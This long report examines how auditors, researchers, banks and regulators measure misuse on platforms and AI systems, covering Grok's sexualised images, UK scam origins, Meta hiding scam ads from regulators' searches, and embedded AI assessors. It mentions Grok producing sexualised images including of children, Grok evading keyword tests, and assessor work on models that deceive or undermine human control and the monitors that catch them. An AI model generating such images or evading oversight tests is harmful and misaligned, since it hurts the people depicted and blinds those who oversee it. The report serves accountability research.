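Advertisers have helped run audits of newspaper circulation for more than a century. In 1914 American advertisers, ad agencies and publishers founded the Audit Bureau of Circulations to check how many copies newspapers and magazines sold. All three groups sat on its board, so publishers could not set the rules alone. Publishers paid for the audits, but they couldn't easily switch to a more lenient auditor because advertisers expected the bureau's figures.

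In 2004, however, *Newsday*, its Spanish-language sister paper *Hoy*, the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Dallas Morning News* admitted that they had overstated their sales. *Newsday* had claimed almost 100,000 more daily sales than it made. Staff at *Newsday* and *Hoy* had invented sales records and misled the bureau's auditors, and several people later pleaded guilty to fraud. The false figures at those two papers came to light after advertisers sued.

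Shared control gave advertisers a say in what counted as a sale, but the auditors still relied heavily on the newspapers' own records. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges took their own samples of smoke and water, so a plant couldn't fool them with false paperwork. A plant might still have run its filters harder on the day of a visit, so the back-checks were unannounced.

### What auditors checked at Meta and under European law

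Meta chose and paid EY to examine its enforcement report. EY also audits Meta's financial accounts, a larger, continuing job that it would not want to lose. EY found the figures in the report fairly stated by Meta's own criteria. It also tested Meta's internal controls over the calculation and concluded that they were effective.

EY took those criteria as given, including the choice to report a share of views, and was not responsible for deciding whether Meta's definition of bullying was too narrow. It also could not object that Meta did not publish other figures, such as the results of its user survey. An auditor could have approved every figure in the report in a year when Meta's staff were privately counting billions of scam ads.

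A large accounting firm also has a reputation to protect, which may keep it more honest than a small auditor in Surat. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in markets with only a few firms, even when their clients hire them, but they say recent American history shows these incentives aren't enough without oversight. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

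The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further than Meta's voluntary audit because it specifies what the auditor must cover. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must be audited every year on whether they meet their duties under the act, such as assessing the risks their services create. They must publish the results and explain how they will respond to criticism, but they still choose and pay the auditor.

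The act tries to limit the conflict of interest. The fee can't depend on the result, and the same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row or sell it related services in the year before or after the audit. Gujarat's ordinary system also limited how long a firm could audit one plant, but its auditors still filed false reports. In the first round of European audits, however, which platforms published in late 2024, auditors gave several paying clients negative conclusions on some of their duties. These conclusions are evidence that a paid auditor can criticise its client, but no second party repeated the tests, so it is unclear whether the auditors found every problem.

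The audits also provide little information about how common a harm is. The act requires platforms to publish how often they remove content and how accurate their automated systems are, but not how prevalent the harm is. X has had to undergo yearly audits, yet none of its first three risk reports mentioned Grok. An auditor can confirm that a company followed a procedure for assessing risks even if the assessment leaves out the product that later causes the most harm.

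### Who would choose, pay and re-check at an AI company

AI companies currently choose their own assessors, even those embedded inside the company. A regulator could instead keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each company at random. Even with only four auditors on the list, none could win clients by being lenient. AI companies could fairly object that an auditor might also work for a rival, and that it would need months to learn how their systems operate. The regulator could let companies reject an auditor over a specific conflict of interest, and could assign each auditor for several years so that it has time to learn the systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial audits for the same reason.

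Whoever assigns the auditor should also decide what the auditor measures. Otherwise the company could give an independent auditor a narrow definition of a scam and receive an accurate figure that leaves out most scammers. This problem did not arise in Gujarat, because the law specified both the pollutants and the limits.

AI companies could pay for audits through a levy, with the regulator setting the auditor's fee. Suppose it costs $2 million to read enough conversations for a reliable misuse rate, but only $1 million to read just those the company's classifier has already flagged. If companies negotiate the price, the cheaper auditor wins the work and reports less misuse. A fixed fee of $2.2 million removes that advantage, but an auditor could still read only the flagged conversations and keep the difference, so someone has to test the result.

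Back-checks would be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a second auditor can read the same conversations, whereas smoke changes from day to day. But misuse is much rarer than pollution. In Gujarat, an auditor who falsified ten readings had only an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding detection if the colleges independently re-checked one reading in five. Now suppose an auditor reads 10,000 conversations and reports 15 harmful ones, a rate of 0.15 percent, when the true rate is 0.3 percent. A second auditor who re-reads 2,000 of them at random should find about six harmful ones. But about 15 percent of the time, the second auditor would by chance find three or fewer, and three is the number to expect if the first report were accurate.

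The second auditor should therefore re-read a larger share of the conversations that look suspicious, especially those from paying accounts, and correct for this oversampling when calculating the rate. It should also search with its own classifier. If both auditors use the company's classifier to decide what to read, they will miss the same scams, agree with each other, and earn any bonus offered for agreement.

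Regulators may be tempted to drop the back-checks, as happened in Gujarat, because the checks require skilled people every year and most checks will probably find nothing wrong. A law could make them harder to drop by letting a company call a misuse rate "audited" only after a second party has repeated part of the audit.

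## Measuring harm without the company's help

An auditor can read a company's records only if the company or the law allows it. Researchers, banks and campaigners without that access have measured harm using public posts, victims' reports, test accounts, surveys and conversations that users provide. The company doesn't choose their definitions or samples, but outsiders see only part of the harm, and some have their own motives.

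### Sampling Grok's public images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. It classed 12,995 of them (65 percent) as sexualised, and 101 of these appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, so the Center estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the Center's results.

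For a random sample of *n* images, of which a share *p* is sexualised, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With *p* at 0.65 and *n* at 20,000, the margin is 0.66 percentage points, which puts the total number of sexualised images between 2.97 and 3.03 million. The estimate for children is much less precise because it depends on 101 images. A count of 101 in one sample is consistent with a true average of 82 to 123 across many such samples, so the number on X was probably between 19,000 and 28,000. That margin is about 20 percent of the estimate, compared with 1 percent for all sexualised images.

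Mistakes in classification matter more. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), the Center had an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, label the images, and the model achieved an F1 score of 95 percent. This score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged images that really are sexualised:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

A model can score 95 percent with few false positives and few misses, or with somewhat more of one of them. The true number of sexualised images is the number flagged times precision, divided by sensitivity, so the same score is compatible with quite different totals. The totals in the table are based on the assumption that the score applies to the label "sexualised".

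| Precision | Sensitivity | True share of images | Total on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 65% | 3.0 million |
| 100% | 90.5% | 72% | 3.3 million |
| 90.5% | 100% | 59% | 2.7 million |

The total could be off by about 300,000 images in either direction, ten times the sampling error. Readers could correct it if they knew precision and sensitivity separately.

False alarms could have ruined the estimate for images of children. If the model had wrongly labelled one image in 200 as showing a child, it would have produced about 100 false cases, as many as the Center found. The Center's staff therefore checked every image with that label. This check removes false alarms but can't find children the model missed. If the model caught only two thirds of the images of children, the true total would be about 35,000. The Center also counted only people who were “clearly under the age of 18”, which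 leaves out many older teenagers. The figure of 23,000 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The 3 million figure is easier to misread. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the Center's definition, which covers sexual positions and sexual fluids but also anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center did not examine the users' requests or the original photographs, so it couldn't tell how many images showed real people, whether an original was already sexualised, or whether the person had consented. Even so, an AI-written summary in an incident database, OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all 3 million as "non-consensual".

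The New York Times separately estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One model detected women and the other classified images as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection by hand. They found sexualised images of women in at least 41 percent of posts and applied that share to the 4.4 million images Grok posted over the nine days.

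The Times counted only images of women, which explains most of the gap between its 1.8 million and the Center's 3 million. The Independent reports that almost 2 million of the Center's images showed women, or about 43 percent of everything Grok posted. The two teams' counts for women are therefore close, although they used different models and definitions.

A third count suggests that the agreement may be partly luck. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53 percent. Of those people, 81 percent were women. If the same were true of the Center's images, about 2.4 million of them would show women. Bouchaud confirmed the AI model's labels on 100 images, which is enough to detect large errors but leaves a margin of about ten percentage points.

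Bouchaud also checked the images that the model had judged to show someone aged 18 or younger, and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire. That is 0.15 percent of the sample, compared with 0.5 percent in the Center's sample. Chance can't explain a gap that large. Most of Bouchaud's week came before the craze took off on 31 December, and "minimal attire" is narrower than the Center's definition.

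Other estimates differ even more. One researcher calculated that 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualised, TechSpot reported. The detection company Copyleaks identified roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*, while the Center's total works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute. Copyleaks tried to count the images that matter most, those made without consent, but it observed only one stream of images and called its estimate conservative. The number of people whose photographs Grok undressed against their will is still unknown. One hint is Bouchaud's finding that 97.5 percent of replies calling on Grok came from someone other than the original poster, but these replies include ordinary questions as well as requests for images.

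Sampling also let the Center check what X did afterwards. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X. The sample had only about 100 such images, so the margin of error is nine percentage points either way, but even 20 percent would be a serious failure. Engadget also reported that anyone with the direct address of an image from a deleted post could still open it. X could have published a large, accurate count of deleted posts without revealing either fact.

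Public posts can also reveal misuse that no AI company has on record. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied fake nude images on the message board 4chan. People can make many of these images with models on their own computers. One program selected sexually explicit images, a second detected entirely artificial pictures, and a third detected real photographs in which only parts of the body had been changed. Both the first and third programs have to detect an altered photograph for it to be counted, so if each catches 90 percent, together they catch 81 percent. The study found a shift in targets from celebrities toward people the users know. It can't measure how many such images people make but never post.

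### Asking victims where the scam began

British banks record where authorised push payment scams began. In these scams, a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. When a victim reports one, a bank employee asks where it started and picks an answer from a list that includes Facebook, eBay, phone calls and "entity unknown". Most banks enter the case into a shared system for tracing stolen money. The Payment Systems Regulator used its legal powers to make the 14 largest banking groups hand over these records for 2023. Its report, *Unmasking how fraudsters target UK consumers in the digital age* (2024), counts only the 222,534 cases that the banks had investigated and confirmed.

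| Where the scam began | Share of cases | Share of money lost | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's platforms | 54% | 18% | £530 |
| Phone calls and texts | 12% | 31% | £4,000 |
| Email | 2% | 10% | £8,900 |
| Unknown | 9% | 16% | £2,900 |

The 54 percent and 18 percent figures are both correct, but the first helps a bank that wants Meta to pay, and the second helps Meta. About 83 percent of the cases on Meta's platforms were purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive, and most of these involve fairly small sums. Fraudsters who pose as the police or a bank usually phone their victims, and they often try to empty the account.

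The regulator lists many ways the records can be wrong. Victims may forget where they first met the fraudster, or instead name the place where they agreed to pay. Someone who met a fraudster on a dating site and then talked by phone may tell the bank that the scam began by phone. A victim of someone posing as Amazon staff may blame Amazon. Banks also interpret the categories differently, and the regulator attributed some odd results to these differences.

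Sorting the answers by industry causes another problem. The regulator classes WhatsApp, which Meta owns, as social media, but the banks class it as telecommunications in their own statistics. WhatsApp accounted for about 5 percent of cases, so moving it to telecommunications would cut social media's share from 56 to 51 percent and raise telecommunications' share from 12 to 17 percent. Meta's total would stay the same, but a reader comparing the two sets of statistics could easily mistake the difference for a change in crime.

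The figures also don't show how risky each platform is. Facebook had 34 percent of cases partly because so many people use it. To compare it fairly with a smaller marketplace, the regulator would need to divide each platform's cases by its number of users or sales, and only the platforms have reliable counts of these.

Newer data show a trend but don't name individual platforms. *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade association UK Finance, includes only cases in which the customer lost money in its totals.

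| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that began online | 78% | 76% | 70% | 66% |
| Cases of unknown origin | 1% | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| Losses that began online | 36% | 30% | 29% | 32% |
| Losses of unknown origin | 4% | 11% | 18% | 24% |

The online share of cases fell by 12 percentage points in three years, but more than half of this fall may come from a growing number of cases with unknown origins. Among cases with a known origin, the online share fell only from 79 to 74 percent. The online share of losses in these cases rose from about 38 to 42 percent, even though the published share fell. The number of scams that began online may also have risen slightly, from about 162,000 in 2022 to about 164,000 in 2025, if UK Finance's percentages apply to all the cases it counts.

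Banks have a motive to blame technology companies, because British rules have made them reimburse most victims since October 2024 and UK Finance wants technology and telecommunications firms to contribute. Individual banks report shares similar to the regulator's. The online bank Revolut put Meta's share of its scam reports at 62 percent in the first half of 2024, according to City AM's *Revolut slams Meta for falling ‘woefully short’ in tackling scams*. Lloyds traced two thirds of its customers' purchase fraud reports to Meta in the year to March 2026, according to Sellers (2026), *Banks absorb the bill for Meta's fraud problem. Insurers are next*. Their agreement is only moderately reassuring, because banks share the motive and most use the same system.

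A survey that did not rely on the banks supports the same conclusion. *Scammers thriving on Meta inflict lasting damage on their victims’ mental health*, from the consumer group Which?, reports on a polling firm's June 2026 survey of 1,501 British fraud victims. Among those tricked into paying, 28 percent named Facebook, 17 percent WhatsApp and 10 percent Instagram. If nobody named more than one, these add up to 55 percent, almost exactly the regulator's figure for 2023. But WhatsApp's share was much larger than in the banks' records, so the totals may match by coincidence. Which? campaigns for tougher rules on platforms, and its press release exaggerates the results a little by calling 17 percent “almost one in four”.

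Meta told City AM that fraud affects several industries, that only cooperation can solve it and that banks should join its information-sharing programme. It told Which? that scammers are determined criminals who work across the internet, and that Meta fights them because they are bad for its users and its business. These are reasonable objections to making Meta pay for the whole loss, since a bank also let the payment through, but they don't explain why so many victims name Meta's platforms.

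The count misses people who never report the fraud. In a survey of victims by the Payment Systems Regulator (2024), 75 percent said they had reported it to a bank or someone else. The count also falls when banks get better at stopping fraudulent payments. If a platform carries as many scams as last year but banks block twice as many of the resulting transfers, fewer people lose money and the platform appears to have improved.

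The main difficulty with AI is that victims rarely know which model wrote a scam message, so if banks added chatbots to their list, employees would mostly record guesses. Counting harm from victims' reports could work for AI products that people use directly, such as a companion app that pressures a lonely customer to spend money.

### Test accounts and surveys

An outsider can also open an account and ask an AI system for something it should refuse. One clear example is enough to disprove a company's claim that it has ended a practice. In April 2026, NCOSE (2026), an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, said its research had found that Good Rudi, a Grok chatbot for children, could hold sexually explicit conversations. The group also cited NBC News, which found that people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes despite its owner's promises to stop this.

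A test can't show how common the practice is, because the number of harmful answers depends on two things:

harmful answers = harmful requests × share of them that the model fulfils

A tester can estimate what share of harmful requests a model fulfils, but not how many such requests users make. Even if a model refuses all 300 test requests, the true share it fulfils could still be as high as 1 percent, because with no successes in *n* tries, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*. If users made a million such requests a day, the model could give up to 10,000 harmful answers daily.

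Real offenders may also succeed more often than testers, since they can spend hours rewording a request and share methods that work. Testers risk losing their accounts, because the provider can't easily tell them from the offenders they imitate. They also generally can't ask for images of child sexual abuse, because making one is a crime, so outside tests are least useful for the most serious harm.

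Surveys can cover harm from every AI system, including those that run on private computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 percent, or about 350 people, said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. If the sample was random, the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points.

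Mistaken answers could again matter more than chance. If one in 100 people who had not been victims answered yes by mistake, the true share would be about 1.2 percent rather than 2.2. But many victims never learn that an image of them exists, and they would answer no. The survey can't show which error is larger, and few victims could name the program that made the image. Still, if researchers repeated the survey every year with the same wording, both errors might stay fairly stable, and a clear rise in the share answering yes would probably reflect a rise in the harm.

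### Conversations that users hand over

Some researchers study real chatbot conversations with the users' permission. They ask people to donate their chat histories, or offer free use of a chatbot to anyone who lets them publish the chats. The WildChat collection, for example, came from people who got free access to ChatGPT this way. The researchers then run a classifier over the conversations, or read a sample, and calculate the share that involves misuse.

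The result depends heavily on who takes part. In the earlier example, 1,500 of a chatbot's million weekly users write scam messages, a true rate of 0.15 percent. The table shows what researchers would find if they made no classification errors and 1 percent of ordinary users contributed, but scammers were less or more willing to do so.

| Scammers who contribute | Ordinary users in the collection | Scammers in the collection | Apparent rate |
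|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 9,985 | about 1 | about 0.01% |
| 1% | 9,985 | 15 | 0.15% |
| 5% | 9,985 | 75 | 0.75% |

The first row is likely when people donate their own histories, because a scammer is unlikely to send researchers evidence of a crime. The last row could describe a free service that asks for no name or payment card, which might suit people who want to stay anonymous. Giving more weight to underrepresented groups such as older people, as pollsters usually do, doesn't correct the donated sample, because scammers are still less likely to donate than honest users of the same age and country.

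When misuse is this rare, a classifier's false alarms can also outnumber the real cases. Most of the "harmful chats" counted in a headline about such a collection could therefore be mistakes, or crude jokes and erotic fiction that hurt nobody.

These collections are more useful for comparing methods. If two research teams disagree about what counts as a scam, they can publish their labels for the same conversations, and anyone can read the chats and decide who is right. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's estimates of users in distress or Anthropic's estimate of revenue from customers who broke its rules this way. Donated histories are also better suited to studying dependence on a chatbot, since people who think a chatbot has harmed them have a reason to contribute. But for the same reason, those people would probably be overrepresented.

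### Cleaning up the searches that regulators run

A company can improve its result in an outside test by finding out what the testers look at. Meta did this in Japan, according to a December 2025 Reuters investigation reprinted by Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. Since 2018 Meta has run an Ad Library where anyone can search the adverts on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 Japanese regulators were angry about investment scams and fake celebrity endorsements, and were using the library as what one Meta document called a “simple test” of how well the company tackled fraud.

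Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find fraudulent adverts. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking adverts from both the Ad Library and Meta's platforms. Internal documents described this as managing the “prevalence perception” of scams and making them “not findable” for “regulators, investigators, and journalists”. By the end, staff had gone four days without finding any scams in these searches. A prominent member of the ruling party told the local press that fraudulent adverts were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the identity checks on advertisers that Meta feared.

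Meta then used the method in other countries. It built lists of keywords for each one "to mimic what regulators may search for", and added the tactic to a general plan for dealing with regulators in the United States, Europe, India and elsewhere. It also changed the library so that searches now show only active adverts unless the user asks for more. A scam that ran for two days before Meta blocked it no longer appears by default, although people may have lost money to it. Meta's software also rechecks every advert that appears in a new search, so a regulator who repeats a search may find fewer scams the second time.

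Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that there is nothing misleading about removing scam adverts. He argued that because Meta deletes them from its platforms as well as from the library, fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platforms. That is true, but the two numbers can fall by very different amounts. If 100,000 scam adverts are running and the regulators' searches would find 5,000 of them, deleting only those 5,000 would reduce the number the searches find to zero but cut the total by just 5%.

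| | Scam adverts before | After the clean-up | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the regulators' searches | 5,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Not found by them | 95,000 | 95,000 | 0% |
| All | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5% |

Users are slightly safer, as Stone says, but regulators who trusted their searches would conclude that Meta had solved the problem. Stone's argument holds if the searches cover nearly all scam adverts, or if Meta removes scams just as well when nobody is likely to search for them. It might also hold if scammers depended on a few famous names. Meta's documents suggest that none of this was the aim, since staff chose the keywords by asking what regulators would type. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater".

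Regulators can detect such a clean-up by keeping some of their searches secret. They could split 200 search terms at random into two lists, let Meta see only the first, and run both every few months. If scams fell by 60 percent on both lists, Meta would probably have reduced fraud in general. If they fell by 95 percent on the first and 10 percent on the second, Meta would have mainly removed the scams that the terms it knew about would find. The regulators would have to replace the secret terms after each use, because Meta can see what people search for in its library. A random sample of all adverts would be better, because keyword searches can't find a scam that consists of a picture.

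The same thing can happen to tests of AI systems. In January 2026, X promised to stop Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A tester who asked only for bikinis would have reported that the problem was nearly over. There is no evidence that X had testers in mind, but a company that blocks the words used in news reports will do well on outside tests if testers take their requests from the same reports.

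### Private chats and lost access

Researchers could sample Grok's images because Grok answered users in public. Conversations on its separate app and website are private, as they are with most chatbots. After X restricted the public account, a new sample of posts would have shown a steep fall in images even if some users had moved to the app. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes topless pictures of girls that the British organisation learned of only because people shared them on a dark web forum and said Grok had made them. Nobody outside the company can use such a discovery to estimate how many similar pictures users kept to themselves.

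Even public data is available only as long as the platform allows it. The Times got its total for Grok's images from Tweet Binder, a firm that collects posts from X. Engadget considers such firms' data reliable because they take it from X's interface for outside software. But X controls that interface and can close it or raise the price.

X has also refused researchers' requests for data. In June 2025 the campaign group AlgorithmWatch asked for data under the European Union's Digital Services Act to study the promotion of "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs. X replied that the group had not shown a connection to the risks the law covers, and it did not answer the group's complaint. According to Marsh in *Sexualized images on X*, X has sent the same reply to many other applicants. Apple and Google made access to data from their app stores fairly easy, while Meta attached burdensome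 rules, some of which make it harder for researchers to report their findings. At the end of 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. By then AlgorithmWatch had waited about six months, and the flood of Grok images began weeks later.

Outsiders who collect data without a company's help may be sued. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X, which the Center had used to show a rise in hate speech after he bought the company. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal by Musk's side was still pending in January 2026, when the Center published its count of Grok's images. Such a case, like DoubleVerify's suit against Adalytics, can discourage smaller groups whatever the outcome, because they have to pay lawyers for years.

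Better access to public data would do little for research on most chatbots. The European right that AlgorithmWatch relied on covers only what a platform already shows to the public, so a company could comply fully without sharing any private conversations.

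## Checks that use the company's own records

The company stores records of private conversations on its computers, so outsiders need a way to access them. A machine can send readings automatically, a law or a court can force the company to hand over documents, an employee can leak them, or the company can invite assessors in. So far the public has learned little through these routes about how common misuse of AI is, although outsiders could measure it with existing methods.

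### Automatic monitors in China

China's central government rewarded local governments for meeting its air pollution targets, and the local governments themselves used to report whether they had met them (VoxDev, *Technology as a tool for governance*, 2020). The central government then installed monitors that measured the air and sent the readings automatically. Greenstone, He and colleagues studied how this change affected reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across (*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, 2022).

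Cities automated their monitoring on different days, which allowed 654 comparisons of readings just before and just after the switch, a method called regression discontinuity. Reported PM10 rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. Starting up a new monitor does not change the actual pollution, and a chance change in the weather would not raise readings in city after city. If the new readings were right, the old ones had shown on average only about 74 percent of the true level (1 ÷ 1.35).

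Some of the jump could have come from better instruments rather than more honest reporting. But in an earlier version of the study, Greenstone and colleagues found that underreporting was greater in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. Officials in the dirtiest cities had the most to hide, so this pattern fits manipulation better than a change of equipment. The false figures also seem to have led people to buy too little protection. Online searches for face masks rose by 200 percent after automation, according to the summary in Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney's *Replication*.

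The suspected manipulators were city officials, and the central government could put its own monitors in their cities. An AI company, by contrast, owns the computers on which a monitor would have to run. Misuse is also harder to measure than dust, because someone has to decide what counts. If a company sent a regulator its daily number of flagged conversations, it could lower that number by raising its threshold for flagging.

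Automatic feeds would work better for numbers that need no judgement, such as total accounts, total conversations, payments from accounts that the company later bans, and days between the first warning and the ban. Anthropic's published counts lack most of these. A regulator could check that the feed covers the whole service by sending 1,000 test messages through different products and seeing whether the total rises by 1,000.

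### Reports that the law requires

Several laws already require companies to report certain events. The table's deadlines for California and the European Union come from *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

| | What the company reports | Who receives it | How the recipient can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Compare it with incidents that members of the public report |
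| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on severity | The EU's AI Office | Demand documents or test the model |
| US law on child sexual abuse material | Apparent abuse material that the company knows about | The CyberTipline | Judge the quality of each report, but not what the company missed |
| X's reports to Ofcom, the British media regulator | Its response when users report suspected hate and terror content, every quarter | Ofcom | Demand more information, or report posts itself and time the response |

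The California law covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If 1,500 scammers each took $30,000 a year from victims, the losses would total $45 million, but they would be spread over thousands of separate crimes, and the company would not have to report them. The European definition of a serious incident is wider and includes a single death, but it would also leave out most everyday scams.

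The CyberTipline duty covers everyday misuse and produces many reports, including more than 126,000 from OpenAI in half a year, but it applies only to what a company has found. X reports to Ofcom on a fixed schedule, which makes it hard to skip a bad quarter. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* says X's first report showed faster reviews, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X takes down illegal content. However, X supplies the figures, and they cover posts that users report. If someone used Grok's private app to undress a person in a picture and nobody reported it, the picture would not appear in the figures.

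All four duties produce counts of known events, so none of them shows how common misuse is. They can also make it safer for a company not to know about misuse, as economic models of disclosure predict. Writing about how AI companies govern their internal use of models, Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that a company may examine its practices less closely if it has to publish what it finds.

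### Courts and whistleblowers

A lawsuit can make public a company's internal documents, which are usually franker than its public statements. Meta's survey of Instagram users and the emails about Potential Reach both became public this way. But courts are slow, and the survey came out more than two years after Meta ran it. Courts can also normally make a company hand over only records that already exist, so a company that never measured misuse of its products has no figure to produce.

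Meta's settlement with the states, worth up to $17.1 billion, shows how expensive such evidence can become. The maximum is about 17 times the highest fines Meta once expected over scam advertising. Law360's *How States' 'Perry Mason Moment' Led To $17B Meta Deal* reports that lawyers representing 29 states quickly changed strategy mid-trial, and that the deal might never have happened otherwise. The case was about harm to young users, but executives at other companies will probably expect larger penalties because of it.

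A settlement improves later figures only if, beyond payment, it requires the company to repeat a measurement on fixed dates and let someone outside it see the data. The states used Meta's own survey against it, so lawyers at other companies may now advise against running one. If companies had to survey users every year, they couldn't follow that advice.

Whistleblowers can reveal that a company chose not to measure a problem, which a search for documents may miss. Peiter Zatko, for example, said that he asked how many spam bots Twitter had and was told that nobody knew. But a whistleblower usually sees only part of the company and may have a grievance, as Zatko might have had after Twitter dismissed him. SB 53 protects staff who warn of catastrophic dangers, but someone who reveals that a company tolerates scammers who are paying customers would mostly have to rely on other laws.

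### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices with much the same tools as its risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides which information qualifies.

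Anthropic compares METR's role to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. But METR's position is weaker, because bank examiners have a legal right to be there, while METR needs Anthropic's consent.

Anthropic's power to redact had a large effect on METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know that much of the supporting evidence is missing.

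Redactions have not always been so heavy. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The heavier redactions may be due to their subject, the speed of research, which is a trade secret. A misuse rate would reveal little about how to build a better model, so a company would have a weaker case for withholding it.

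OpenAI followed in November 2026, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. The table also includes the two assessors working at Anthropic whose tasks are public in some detail.

| Assessor | Company | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, starting with the speed of AI research |
| Accenture | Anthropic | New models' behaviour and the strength of their safeguards |
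| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour by a model in a large training run, and the monitors meant to catch it |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |

None of these assignments involves measuring how much customers misuse the models. OpenAI says its first assessments concern “models during training and internal use” (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Accenture's tests of safeguards come closest, but a test of whether Claude refuses a scam request can't show how many customers make such requests or how many get what they want.

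OpenAI's terms are also narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators in September. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI approves each of them beforehand and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version.

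Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project involving six people over four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

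In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Access to internal chat would matter even more in a study of misuse, because some of the clearest evidence about Meta's scam ads came from staff messages.

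The assessors also depend on the companies to different degrees. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, equipment and office space but does not otherwise pay it. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Anthropic acknowledged that the money should come from a shared fund or from governments, but said that neither source exists yet. It has promised a proposal on government support by 15 December 2026.

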